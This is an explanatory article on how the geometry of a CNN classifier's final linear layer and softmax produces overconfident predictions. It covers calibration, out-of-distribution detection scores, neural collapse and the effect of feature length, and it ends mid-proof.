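# How the geometry of a convolutional classifier's last layer produces overconfidence

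## How the last layer turns an image into a confidence score

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through many layers of small learned filters. An image classifier of this kind has a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. For every image, it returns a probability for each class, and these add up to one. The largest probability serves as the network's confidence in its answer, and people who deploy such networks use it to decide whether to rely on the answer or pass the image to a human.

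The confidence score is often too high. A classifier for handwritten digits has no output for "not a digit", so it can label a picture of something else as a seven with probability 0.99. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which focus on the last layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a single list of numbers, and the last layer compares this list with one learned list per class. These lists are vectors, so overconfidence is partly a question of their geometry, meaning how long they are, where they point, and whether a few directions outweigh the rest.

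### From the feature map to the logits

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. This section uses the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, as an example. Its input is a 224 × 224 pixel crop of an image. Successive stages shrink the grid and add channels, and the last stage produces a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels (512 in the 18-layer and 34-layer versions). Each channel responds to some learned visual pattern, so this final feature map records how strongly each of 2,048 patterns is present around each of 49 positions. The last stage ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of the map is negative.

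Global average pooling then takes the mean of each channel over the 49 positions, producing the image's feature vector h, which contains 2,048 numbers. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step to replace the large fully connected layers in earlier networks, because an average has no parameters to overfit and is less sensitive to an object's position in the image. In that design, each class had its own channel and the averages went straight into the output. ResNet instead passes the averages through a linear layer first.

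The linear layer holds a class vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, for each class k. The raw score of the class, its logit, is

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. With 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet collection of photographs, the layer has a little over two million weights.

Pooling is linear, so averaging before scoring gives the same result as scoring before averaging. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, use this to rewrite a logit, biases aside, as the average of the 49 positions' individual scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already used the same identity to map the image regions that support a class. They also set the biases to zero and found little or no effect on classification,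 which is a good reason to ignore biases in most of the geometry. The identity also implies that shuffling the 49 positions leaves h, the logits and the confidence unchanged. A high logit may come from one patch that matches the class strongly or from a faint match all over the image, and it is impossible to tell which from h.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

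for C classes. Because of the exponential, a lead of 1 in the logits makes a class about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, put part of the blame for high confidence here. Small additions to the logits change the output a great deal, and it is therefore uncommon for a strange image to receive an even spread of probabilities.

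### Length times length times cosine

A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Each logit is therefore

z_k = |w_k| · |h| · cos θ_k + b_k

where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the class vector.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the relevant vectors lie in one plane of the feature space. The class vectors have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and all biases are zero. An image produces a feature vector of length 3 at 40 degrees, between the first two class vectors but closer to the first.

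| Class | Angle to h | Cosine | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40° | 0.766 | 2.298 | 9.96 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 80° | 0.174 | 0.521 | 1.68 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 160° | −0.940 | −2.819 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

The confidence is about 0.85. No step of the calculation depends on whether the image belongs to any of the three classes, so a poor photograph of class 1 and a picture of something outside the list both get 0.85 if they share this feature vector. Turning the vector can lower the confidence only to 0.497, at 60 degrees, halfway between two class vectors. At length 3, no direction in this plane gives each class one third, which would be the natural way to express that the image fits none of the classes.

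In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, Tian, Yung and colleagues (2021) state that the angles in this formula decide the class, while the length of h affects only the confidence, which grows as h gets longer in a fixed direction. The claim about length holds exactly if the biases are zero, because lengthening h then multiplies all logits by the same factor and cannot change their order. If the biases are unequal, lengthening h can change the predicted class. The claim about angles assumes that the class vectors are equally long, since otherwise the class with the smallest angle may not be the one predicted.

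An example from Qi, Brown and Lowe (2017) shows how much confidence depends on length. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* treats each class vector as a template for its class and scales both templates and feature vectors to length 1. With 100 classes, even the best match the formula allows, with cosine 1 for the right class and −1 for the other 99, gives the right class a probability of only 0.069. The paper therefore adds a learned multiplier to make confident answers possible. An ordinary classifier doesn't need one, because nothing in its last layer limits the length of h.

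### Only differences between class vectors matter

Add one and the same vector u to every class vector. Each logit then goes up by u·h, the same amount for all classes, and the numerator and the denominator of the softmax both pick up a factor exp(u·h), which cancels. No probability changes for any image. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) puts the general point in terms of a spare degree of freedom: one may add any number to all the logits of an image, even a number that varies from image to image, and the softmax output stays put. The ratio of two probabilities makes plain what is left:

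p_j / p_k = exp((w_j − w_k)·h + b_j − b_k)

Only the difference between the class vectors (and between the biases) appears.

In the example, let u have length 1 and point at 0 degrees. Adding u to each class vector gives the first a length of 2, while the other two keep length 1 but now point at 60 and 300 degrees. The logits become 4.596, 2.819 and −0.521, each higher by 2.298, and the probabilities are still 0.851, 0.144 and 0.005. The feature vector at 40 degrees is now 20 degrees from the second class vector and 40 degrees from the first, but class 1 still has the highest logit because its vector is twice as long. The raw lengths and angles of class vectors therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of origin. Subtracting the average class vector from all of them removes this ambiguity. That average was already zero in the original example.

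Boubekki and Clemmensen trained a 34-layer ResNet on three datasets and measured the cosine between class vectors and the feature vectors of images. It was between 0.46 and 0.51 for images of the same class, an angle of roughly 60 degrees, and close to zero for images of other classes. They conclude that a class vector marks the half of the space in which its class lies but does not closely resemble the class itself. This is a fair description of the raw vectors. However, feature vectors that come out of a ReLU have no negative entries, so they tend to share a large common component, which can lower these cosines without changing which class scores highest. A cosine of 0.5 therefore does not contradict neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of each class cluster at one point and the class means spread out evenly, because neural collapse describes the features after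 subtracting their overall mean.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the usual tool for finding the main directions in a matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of pieces, each the product of a column vector of length 1, a row vector of length 1, and a non-negative number called the singular value. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. If the rows of the matrix are the class vectors, the row vector of the first piece is the feature direction to which the logits respond most strongly. If the rows are the feature vectors of many images, it is the direction along which those features are largest overall. These two directions can differ, so a statement about "the dominant direction" is ambiguous unless it specifies which matrix was decomposed.

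For the three class vectors in the plane, both singular values are 1.22, so neither direction dominates. Shifting the vectors by u changes the singular values to 2.12 and 1.22. The weight matrix now has a dominant direction, but every probability stays the same.

### Two kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence can mean miscalibration on images from the same source as the training set. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of images in its bin.

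A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points, with confidence well above accuracy. A 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet had a calibration error of 5.5 points. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network gets nearly all its training images right, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out images. It reduced the two errors to 1.3 and 1.9 points without changing the predicted classes. When the biases are zero, temperature scaling is equivalent to shortening every feature vector by the same factor.

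Those results are from 2017, and the newer networks are underconfident on familiar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet when it compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones, including a ResNet. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its confidence was too low, which gave it a calibration error of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling cut the error to 1.6 points. The older models were overconfident, and corrupting the test images with noise, blur and similar distortions made them more so. Networks that end in a linear layer and a softmax are therefore not always overconfident.

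High confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) images is a separate failure. These images come from a different source than the training set and usually contain none of the training classes, so there is no correct label to check a confidence of 0.8 against. Calibration on familiar images is therefore no evidence of how well a classifier's confidence behaves on OOD images.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014, usually cited as 2015) gave an early demonstration of this overconfidence. It used an evolutionary algorithm to create images for AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class, alters one at random, and replaces the current best in any class where the network gives the altered image a higher probability. Some runs altered individual pixels, and others altered a small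 formula that generates regular patterns. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes, although a person who hadn't seen the label would not recognize the object in them. The images made by altering pixels reached a median of only 22%, but 45 classes still ended up with images at 99% or more.

Their leading hypothesis concerned the geometry of the space of images, not of the last layer. A classifier divides the whole space among its classes, so a class's region can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. A point deep inside that region gets high confidence, however far it is from any real photograph.

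*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on newer networks. Under the original settings, the patterned images got a median confidence of 91% on AlexNet and 52% on ResNet-50, which was the hardest of the three networks to fool by this method. A longer search raised the ResNet-50 figure to 82%. A simpler search introduced in the paper, which starts from a black image and changes about 1% of it, reached 98% on ResNet-50. AlexNet was also fooled, although it has fully connected layers where ResNet-50 has global average pooling, so pooling cannot be necessary for overconfidence. Both networks have a linear last layer and a softmax.

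Fooling images come from a search for high confidence, so they show that confident regions exist far from the training data but not how often an ordinary unfamiliar image lands in one. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested images that nobody had optimised. A small, fully connected digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, gave photographs of scenes an average of 72%. Both numbers are far too high for pictures that contain none of the classes. But familiar images usually scored higher still, so confidence is a usable but imperfect OOD detector.

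### Scores for detecting unfamiliar images

AUROC, one of two measures of detection quality that recur in this literature, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD image. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% for the CIFAR-10 network on the scene photographs, even though its average confidence on them was 72%. A network can therefore be badly overconfident on OOD images and still usually score them lower than familiar ones.

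FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

The energy score is the main alternative to confidence as a detector. It is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and it is higher for images that look familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the score for this purpose, defines energy with a minus sign and uses the negative energy as the score, which is equivalent. In the three-class example, the energy score is 2.46. The logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy score, here 2.30 − 2.46 = −0.16. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore raises the energy score but leaves the confidence unchanged.

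In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number receive nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. How large the improvement looks across datasets depends on the measure. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the energy score lowered the FPR95 of their CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On a dataset of textures, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2% even though FPR95 improved.

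Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, interpret the energy score as an unnormalised log-density of the image. They note that adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes the score but not the class probabilities. In the example, the shift by u raises the energy score from 2.46 to 4.76. Since the size of the increase, u·h, differs between images, a shift can reverse the order in which the score ranks two of them. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so these shifts do not affect it. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the score on familiar images, but the loss alone cannot guarantee this. Other parts of training, such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights, must also influence the level of the logits.

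*CORE* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, points out that confidence, the energy score and the largest logit are all functions of the logits, which depend only on the part of the feature vector that lies in the span of the class vectors. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from a feature vector h of 2,048 numbers, so h can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If an unfamiliar image's feature vector differs from a training photograph's only along those directions, the two images get the same confidence and the same energy score.

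## How training arranges the class directions

The class vectors determine which parts of a feature vector can affect the confidence. They start out random, so any order in their final arrangement comes from training. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes a loss on a small batch of labelled images and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the last layer, the gradient is short enough to write out in full.

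### What one image does to the vectors

The usual loss is the cross-entropy. For an image of class y, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Its derivative with respect to a logit is p_k for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the right one. Since z_k = w_k·h + b_k, the chain rule multiplies these errors by the class vectors to get the gradient for h, and by h to get the gradient for each class vector. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so up to the step size:

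- h moves by w_y − (p_1 w_1 + … + p_C w_C)
- w_y moves by (1 − p_y) h
- every other w_k moves by −p_k h

The bracket in the first line is an average of the class vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. Training therefore pushes the feature vector h toward its own class vector and away from those of competing classes, and the push fades as p_y approaches 1. This happens indirectly, because h is computed from the weights of the earlier layers. Backpropagation carries the gradient of h into those layers, and the resulting weight changes shift h roughly in this direction, along with the feature vectors of other images.

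In the earlier three-class example, the feature vector h has length 3 and points at 40 degrees, and the class probabilities are 0.851, 0.144 and 0.005. If the image belongs to class 1, the push on h has length 0.25 and points at −28 degrees. It turns h toward the first class vector and lengthens it a little. If the image belongs to class 2, the push has length 1.48, almost six times as long, because the network assigned a probability of 0.851 to the wrong class.

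In the first case, w_1 gains 0.149 h, while w_2 loses 0.144 h and w_3 loses 0.005 h. Features and class vectors thus turn toward each other at the same time, as Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regular Polytope Networks*. If the class vectors are fixed, only the features can turn.

The loss changes a class vector only by adding and subtracting feature vectors. Weight decay, a standard addition that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, gradually removes the random starting value. Once decay of strength λ and the loss balance each other,

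λ w_k = average over all training images of (t_k − p_k) h

where t_k is 1 for images of class k and 0 for the rest. So a class vector is a contrast. Features of its own class enter with a plus sign and features of all other classes with a minus sign. Images that the network already classifies with near certainty contribute almost nothing, and the hard ones contribute most.

For each image, the right class's vector gains (1 − p_y) h and the wrong classes' vectors together lose the same amount, so no image can change the sum of the class vectors. Weight decay still shrinks the sum, and nothing in the loss restores it. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that under SGD with weight decay the sum goes to zero exponentially fast, whatever the earlier layers look like.

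The sum shrinks exponentially, but this can still be slow. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a weight decay of 0.0005, it halves in about 28,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step over into the next, cuts this to about 2,800 steps if the decay is part of the gradient. Weight decay therefore determines the centring, which the softmax leaves arbitrary.

### Neural collapse

The gradients show which way the vectors move but not where they end up. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured the end state in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The terminal phase begins when the network gets practically all its training images right. Training continues after that, because the loss can still fall. Write μ_k for the mean feature vector of class k and μ_G for the mean over all training images. Papyan and colleagues found that four properties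 emerge:

- Variability collapse: the feature vectors of a class converge to μ_k, so the scatter within classes becomes negligible beside the distances between them.
- Simplex arrangement: the centred class means μ_k − μ_G become equally long, and every pair forms the same, widest possible angle.
- Self-duality: the class vectors line up with the centred class means, up to one common scale factor.
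- Nearest-mean rule: the network chooses the class whose mean is closest to h.

A simplex arrangement is easy to construct. Give each of C classes its own axis, with a vector of length 1 along it, subtract the average of these C vectors from each, and rescale to length 1. In matrix form, with I the identity matrix and 1 a column of C ones, the result is

M = √(C/(C−1)) · (I − (1/C) 1 1ᵀ)

and the columns of M are the C vectors. Rotating or rescaling them all together gives another simplex arrangement. For three classes, the columns are proportional to (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), which form the 120-degree star of the running example.

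The cosine between any two columns is −1/(C−1), the lowest possible for C equally spaced directions. If all pairs of C unit vectors have cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)c, which cannot be negative. The angle between columns is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for a thousand, so with many classes the directions are almost perpendicular. In a fully collapsed classifier, the matrix has C − 1 equal singular values and one that is zero, so no class direction dominates the others.

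The construction also shows how the features can form a simplex even though a ReLU keeps them non-negative. The vectors along the axes have no negative entries, and the cosines between them become negative only after we subtract the mean.

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they tried 25 learning rates (10 for ImageNet) and analysed the network with the lowest final test error. In the 21 selected networks, lengths and angles became more uniform as training went on, the cosines approached −1/(C−1), and the distance between the rescaled class vectors and class means shrank. The within-class scatter kept falling long after the training error reached zero.

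Test accuracy rose only slightly, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. It fell in three of the 21 networks, two of them on ImageNet, where DenseNet lost 2.7 points.

Self-duality follows from variability collapse and the simplex arrangement. Suppose that each class has collapsed to its mean, the classes are equally large, and every wrong class gets the same probability q. The balance between loss and decay then simplifies to

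λ w_k = q (μ_k − μ_G)

so the class vector is the centred class mean times q/λ. Papyan and colleagues prove the same alignment for a classifier trained with squared error and for the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, which is where gradient descent on the cross-entropy tends if the features stay fixed.

The nearest-mean rule takes one more line:

|h − μ_k|² = |h − μ_G|² − 2 (μ_k − μ_G)·(h − μ_G) + |μ_k − μ_G|²

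The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last if the centred means have equal length. The class with the smallest distance therefore has the largest dot product, and the biases account for the shift by μ_G. The rule holds for any feature vector, however far it is from all the means.

The nearest-mean rule alone is weak evidence of collapse, because Zhao and colleagues observed it in every network whose training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three properties had developed.

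### The optimiser affects how far collapse goes

Collapse is a limit that no finite training run reaches, so experiments can only measure how close a network gets. Zhao and colleagues did this in about 3,900 runs, mostly of two nine-layer convolutional networks on three small datasets, with six optimisers and a range of learning rates, momentum values and decay strengths. The table shows the run with the best self-duality for each of three optimisers, and zero would be perfect in every column.

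| Optimiser | Sum of class vectors | Variability collapse | Simplex arrangement | Self-duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. AdamW does the same but applies weight decay separately from the rescaling. After rescaling, the steps of the class vectors no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which only the sign of the gradient counts. For each feature, one class's weight then rises by a full step and the other C − 1 weights fall by a full step, so their sum falls by C − 2 steps. They prove that separate decay halts this drift at a non-zero value, whereas decay included in the gradient can flip the signs and bring the sum back to zero.

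Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. This is correct under their definition, which requires the class vectors of a collapsed network to sum to zero. It matters less for confidence than it seems, because a vector common to all class vectors does not affect the probabilities, though it does change the energy score. The self-duality measure compares uncentred class vectors with centred class means, so a common offset registers as misalignment. AdamW had the best values in the table on the two measures that use only the features.

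Collapse also seems only weakly related to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues moved weight decay in small steps from AdamW's version to Adam's, keeping the total fixed. The collapse measures improved smoothly, but validation accuracy hardly changed. Two SGD runs with different momentum reached almost the same training loss but clearly different geometry, so a low training loss does not determine the arrangement either.

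### Why the simplex is optimal when features are free

Most of the theory of neural collapse replaces the network with something much simpler. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) drops the earlier layers and treats the feature vector of each training image as a free variable, like a weight. The reasoning is that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training images. That paper used squared error. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared lengths:

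average loss + (λ_W/2) · sum of all |w_k|² + (λ_H/2) · sum of all |h_i|²

They also include biases, with a penalty of their own.

Variability collapse follows almost directly from the setup of this model. Each image has its own feature vector, which is optimized directly instead of being computed from pixels. If the class vectors are held fixed, the loss and the penalty are the same function of the feature vector for any two images of the same class. That function has a single minimum, so both feature vectors end up there.

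The penalties on the lengths of w_k and h align the two vectors. A large logit for the right class requires a large w_k·h, and the vectors can be shortest for a given dot product when they are parallel. The equal angles come from the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest, for a fixed average of the wrong logits, when those logits are all equal.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally large and h has at least as many entries as there are classes, every global minimum is a simplex arrangement with fully collapsed features. They also prove that if h has more entries than there are classes, the objective has no other local minima. All other points where the gradient is zero are saddles with a downhill direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes them. The result does not depend on a particular optimiser, and when they trained ResNet-18 with SGD, Adam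 and a second-order method, all three led to collapse. These experiments did not include AdamW, so the later results of Zhao and colleagues do not contradict them.

The theorem needs the length penalties because the loss has no minimum without them. Once every training image is classified correctly, lengthening the vectors keeps lowering the loss. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) shows that cross-entropy still favours the simplex without the penalties, but *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) points out that the earlier argument could not rule out convergence to a saddle point.

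Garrod and colleagues give the first proof that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches collapse on the unpenalised cross-entropy. The proof covers a special family of starting weights and requires the number of classes to be a power of two. Even in these cases, the vectors can stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time if they start unfavourably, and with eight or more classes they can at first move away from the simplex by natural measures of distance.

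### What the simplified model leaves out

The largest omission from the unconstrained features model is the image. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* states that the model's features exist only for the training set and that it cannot generalise to test images. Nor can the model describe the feature vector of an unfamiliar image, since a real network computes that vector with filters it learned for other purposes. Zhu and colleagues found collapse even in networks trained on random labels, where the images of a "class" have nothing in common. Collapse on the training set therefore indicates that the network has fitted its labels, and it can occur when the features capture nothing general about the classes.

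The penalty on features also stands in for ordinary weight decay, which acts on the weights of all layers and limits feature length only indirectly. With several penalised layers, the simplex may stop being the best solution. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites work on deeper models in which the penalty favours arrangements that use fewer than the C − 1 dimensions a simplex needs. The theorem assumes equal class sizes and enough dimensions for a simplex.

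### Ten digits in two dimensions

de la Calle, Aller and colleagues (2019) tracked the class vectors and the feature vectors of images through training in *Geometric Interpretation of a CNN's Last Layer*. They used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and a 101-layer ResNet whose feature vector they cut down to two numbers so that they could plot it. Their last layer had no biases.

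With equal numbers of each digit, the network reached 98% accuracy. The ten class vectors pointed in all directions, and the images formed ten clusters. The vectors did not run through the middle of their clusters, so the angles between the images and their class vectors were not as small as they could have been. When de la Calle and colleagues fixed the length of every class vector at 1, the vectors did pass through the clusters, and training reached its best accuracy after 4,000 steps instead of 10,000. In unrestricted training, the class vectors ended close to their starting directions, so the random initialisation largely determined which digits became neighbours.

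The random start mattered much more when some digits were rarer than others. De la Calle and colleagues thinned the training set so that each digit had half as many images as the one before. Three runs with identical settings but different random starts reached training accuracies from 64% to 95% and test accuracies from 33% to 50%. In one plotted run, four of the rarer digits (1, 5, 7 and 9) had no region of the plane, so the network could never predict them.

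A class can vanish from the predictions if the tip of its vector lies inside the polygon formed by the tips of the others, because some other class then scores at least as high in every direction. This can happen to a rare digit because few images lengthen its class vector, while the images of its common neighbours keep pushing that vector away. De la Calle and colleagues avoided this by choosing the starting directions so that digits with similar numbers of images were next to each other. This reduced the spread in test accuracy from 17 percentage points to 4 and raised the average by 18%.

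The differences are probably this large partly because the feature space has only two dimensions, while a simplex of ten classes needs nine. On a circle, each class has two neighbours, and a class vector can change places only by sweeping across another class's region. In a simplex, every class borders every other, and no vector's tip lies inside the hull of the rest. An ordinary ResNet, with 512 or 2,048 features, has room for a simplex of ten classes. The study is good evidence that initialisation can determine the arrangement when the feature space has too few dimensions for a simplex and the data are unbalanced, but its accuracy figures do not apply to networks of normal width.

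### Is a class vector a prototype of its class?

The vector w_k can be read as a typical member of class k, and a high logit as a sign that the input resembles it. Self-duality supports this reading. Seddik and Tamaazousti's *Neural Networks Classify Through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations* also supports it, showing by an asymptotic analysis that the class vectors tend toward the class means for certain activation functions. They also found that starting the last layer from the class means speeds up training on a new task, especially if the new task is similar to the old one.

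Boubekki and Clemmensen came to the opposite conclusion because their class vectors had low cosines, about 0.5, with images of the same class. Class means had higher cosines with those images, at 0.88 on MNIST, 0.79 on STL-10 (a ten-class photo collection) and 0.93 on CUB-200 (a set of 200 bird species). But the class means also had cosines between 0.32 and 0.47 with images of other classes, while those of the class vectors were near zero. This difference reflects the contrast in the gradient derivation, since a class vector leaves out what its class shares with the others.

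A rough calculation can test whether this accounts for the whole gap. It assumes the simplest geometry, in which the feature vectors have equal length, the centred class means form a simplex, and everything else in the features is at right angles to those means. Under these assumptions, the cosines for the class means imply that a class vector pointing exactly along its centred class mean would have cosines of about 0.67, 0.51 and 0.65 with its own images on the three datasets. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured 0.48, 0.46 and 0.51. The common component and the scatter within classes therefore explain most of the shortfall from 1, but the class vectors still seem to be about 25 to 45 degrees from the directions they would have under full collapse.

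Their classification results appear to fit collapse much better. When they replaced the linear layer with a rule that assigns each input to the class of its nearest cluster centre, using five centres per class, test accuracy stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and dropped by only half a point on the other two datasets. A network can evidently follow something close to the nearest-mean rule even when its class vectors match the class means poorly.

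The simplex is also incomplete in practice in that visually similar classes have closer vectors, whereas a perfect simplex puts every pair of class vectors at the same angle. Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2020), in *Redesigning the Classification Layer by Randomizing the Class Representation Vectors*, found that in ordinary networks trained on STL-10, the vectors of vehicles were close to each other and far from those of animals. On CIFAR-100, pairs such as boy and girl had similar vectors. The closer two class vectors were, the more often the network confused the classes, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.82 on four datasets. This correlation doesn't show that close vectors cause the confusion, because classes with similar features would be hard to separate anyway, and the balance equation gives them similar vectors.

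Papyan and colleagues saw the variability within each class vanish on training images, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. New images of a known class still scatter somewhat around the class mean, which complicates OOD detectors that rely on this geometry. The paper also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or on a new task.

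A network can classify accurately without learning its class vectors. Pernici and colleagues fixed the vectors at the corners of a simplex or another regular shape before training and lost no accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did the same with a simplex and also reduced the number of features to the number of classes, which saved over 20% of the memory for a ResNet-18.

Shalev and colleagues drew the class vectors at random and kept them fixed during training. Across three architectures and four datasets, the random vectors gave higher accuracy than learned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 4.4 points, and were at most 0.2 points worse in the other two. A random vector contains no information about what a cat looks like, so the earlier layers learned to map cat images to the direction assigned to cats, and would have learned to use a different direction just as well. A large projection onto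 a class direction therefore shows that the earlier layers responded to an image as they do to images of that class. The class vector contains no independent description of the class against which to check that response.

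## Why confidence rises with feature length

Training arranges the directions of the class vectors, but an ordinary last layer doesn't limit the length of the feature vector. A long enough feature vector gives a near-certain prediction in almost every direction, whether or not any training image has features in that direction.

### Stretching a feature vector

Suppose that all biases are zero and that class c has the highest logit for a feature vector h. Multiplying h by a positive number s multiplies every logit by s. After dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s z_c), the probability of class c is

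p_c(s) = 1 / (1 + sum over k ≠ c of exp(−s (z_c − z_k)))

Because c has the highest logit, no gap z_c − z_k is negative. Raising s therefore makes each exponential smaller or leaves it at 1. The denominator cannot grow, so p_c cannot fall. If no other class ties with c, every exponential goes to zero as s grows, and the confidence approaches 1. A feature vector of length zero gives every class the probability 1/C. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves that multiplying the logit vector by a number above 1 likewise keeps the predicted class and never lowers its probability.

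In the three-class example, h had length 3 and pointed at 40 degrees. The table keeps the direction and changes the length.

| Length of h | Lead of class 1 over class 2 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.851 |
| 10 | 5.92 | 0.997 |

The angles are the same in every row, so the longer vector doesn't match class 1 any better than the shorter one. How fast confidence rises depends on class 1's lead per unit of length. Confidence passes 0.99 at length 3.5 when the feature vector points along the first class vector, at 7.8 when it is 40 degrees away, and at 152 when it is 59 degrees away, one degree from the border with class 2.

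If class 1 has the highest score at h, it also has the highest score at every positive multiple of h. The feature vectors that the network assigns to a class therefore form an unbounded cone with its tip at the origin. In the example, each cone is a 120-degree wedge. Far from the origin, confidence is below 0.99 only within about 2.7 of a border between two wedges. This strip keeps its width while the wedges widen, so at feature length 100, more than 97% of directions give a confidence above 0.99.

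Biases affect confidence mainly when the feature vector is short, because the difference between two biases is fixed, while the difference in scores due to the features grows in proportion to the vector's length. If class 2 has a bias of 2, a vector of length zero is assigned to class 2 with confidence 0.79. As the vector lengthens at 40 degrees, confidence falls to 0.50 at length 3.4, where the prediction switches to class 1, then rises to 0.98 at length 10.

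If the last layer has biases and fewer features than classes, a class can have a bounded region. *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, by Zou, Su and colleagues, proves that no region is bounded if features outnumber classes, as in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Every region then extends to infinity along the feature directions that leave all logits unchanged.

### From long feature vectors to scaled-up images

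The argument so far does not establish whether any image produces a very long feature vector. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) answer this for images with unlimited pixel values in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They prove that, for almost every image x, multiplying all its pixel values by a number α makes the confidence approach 1 as α grows.

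Their proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the whole network computes

f(x) = V x + a

where f(x) is the vector of logits, V is a matrix with one row v_k per class, and a is a vector of constants. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are linear and fit this form, and max pooling adds only more pieces. The images that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. There are finitely many units, hence finitely many patterns and finitely many regions.

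As α grows, the point αx moves outward from the origin along a ray. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray changes region only finitely many times, and beyond some value of α it stays in one region.

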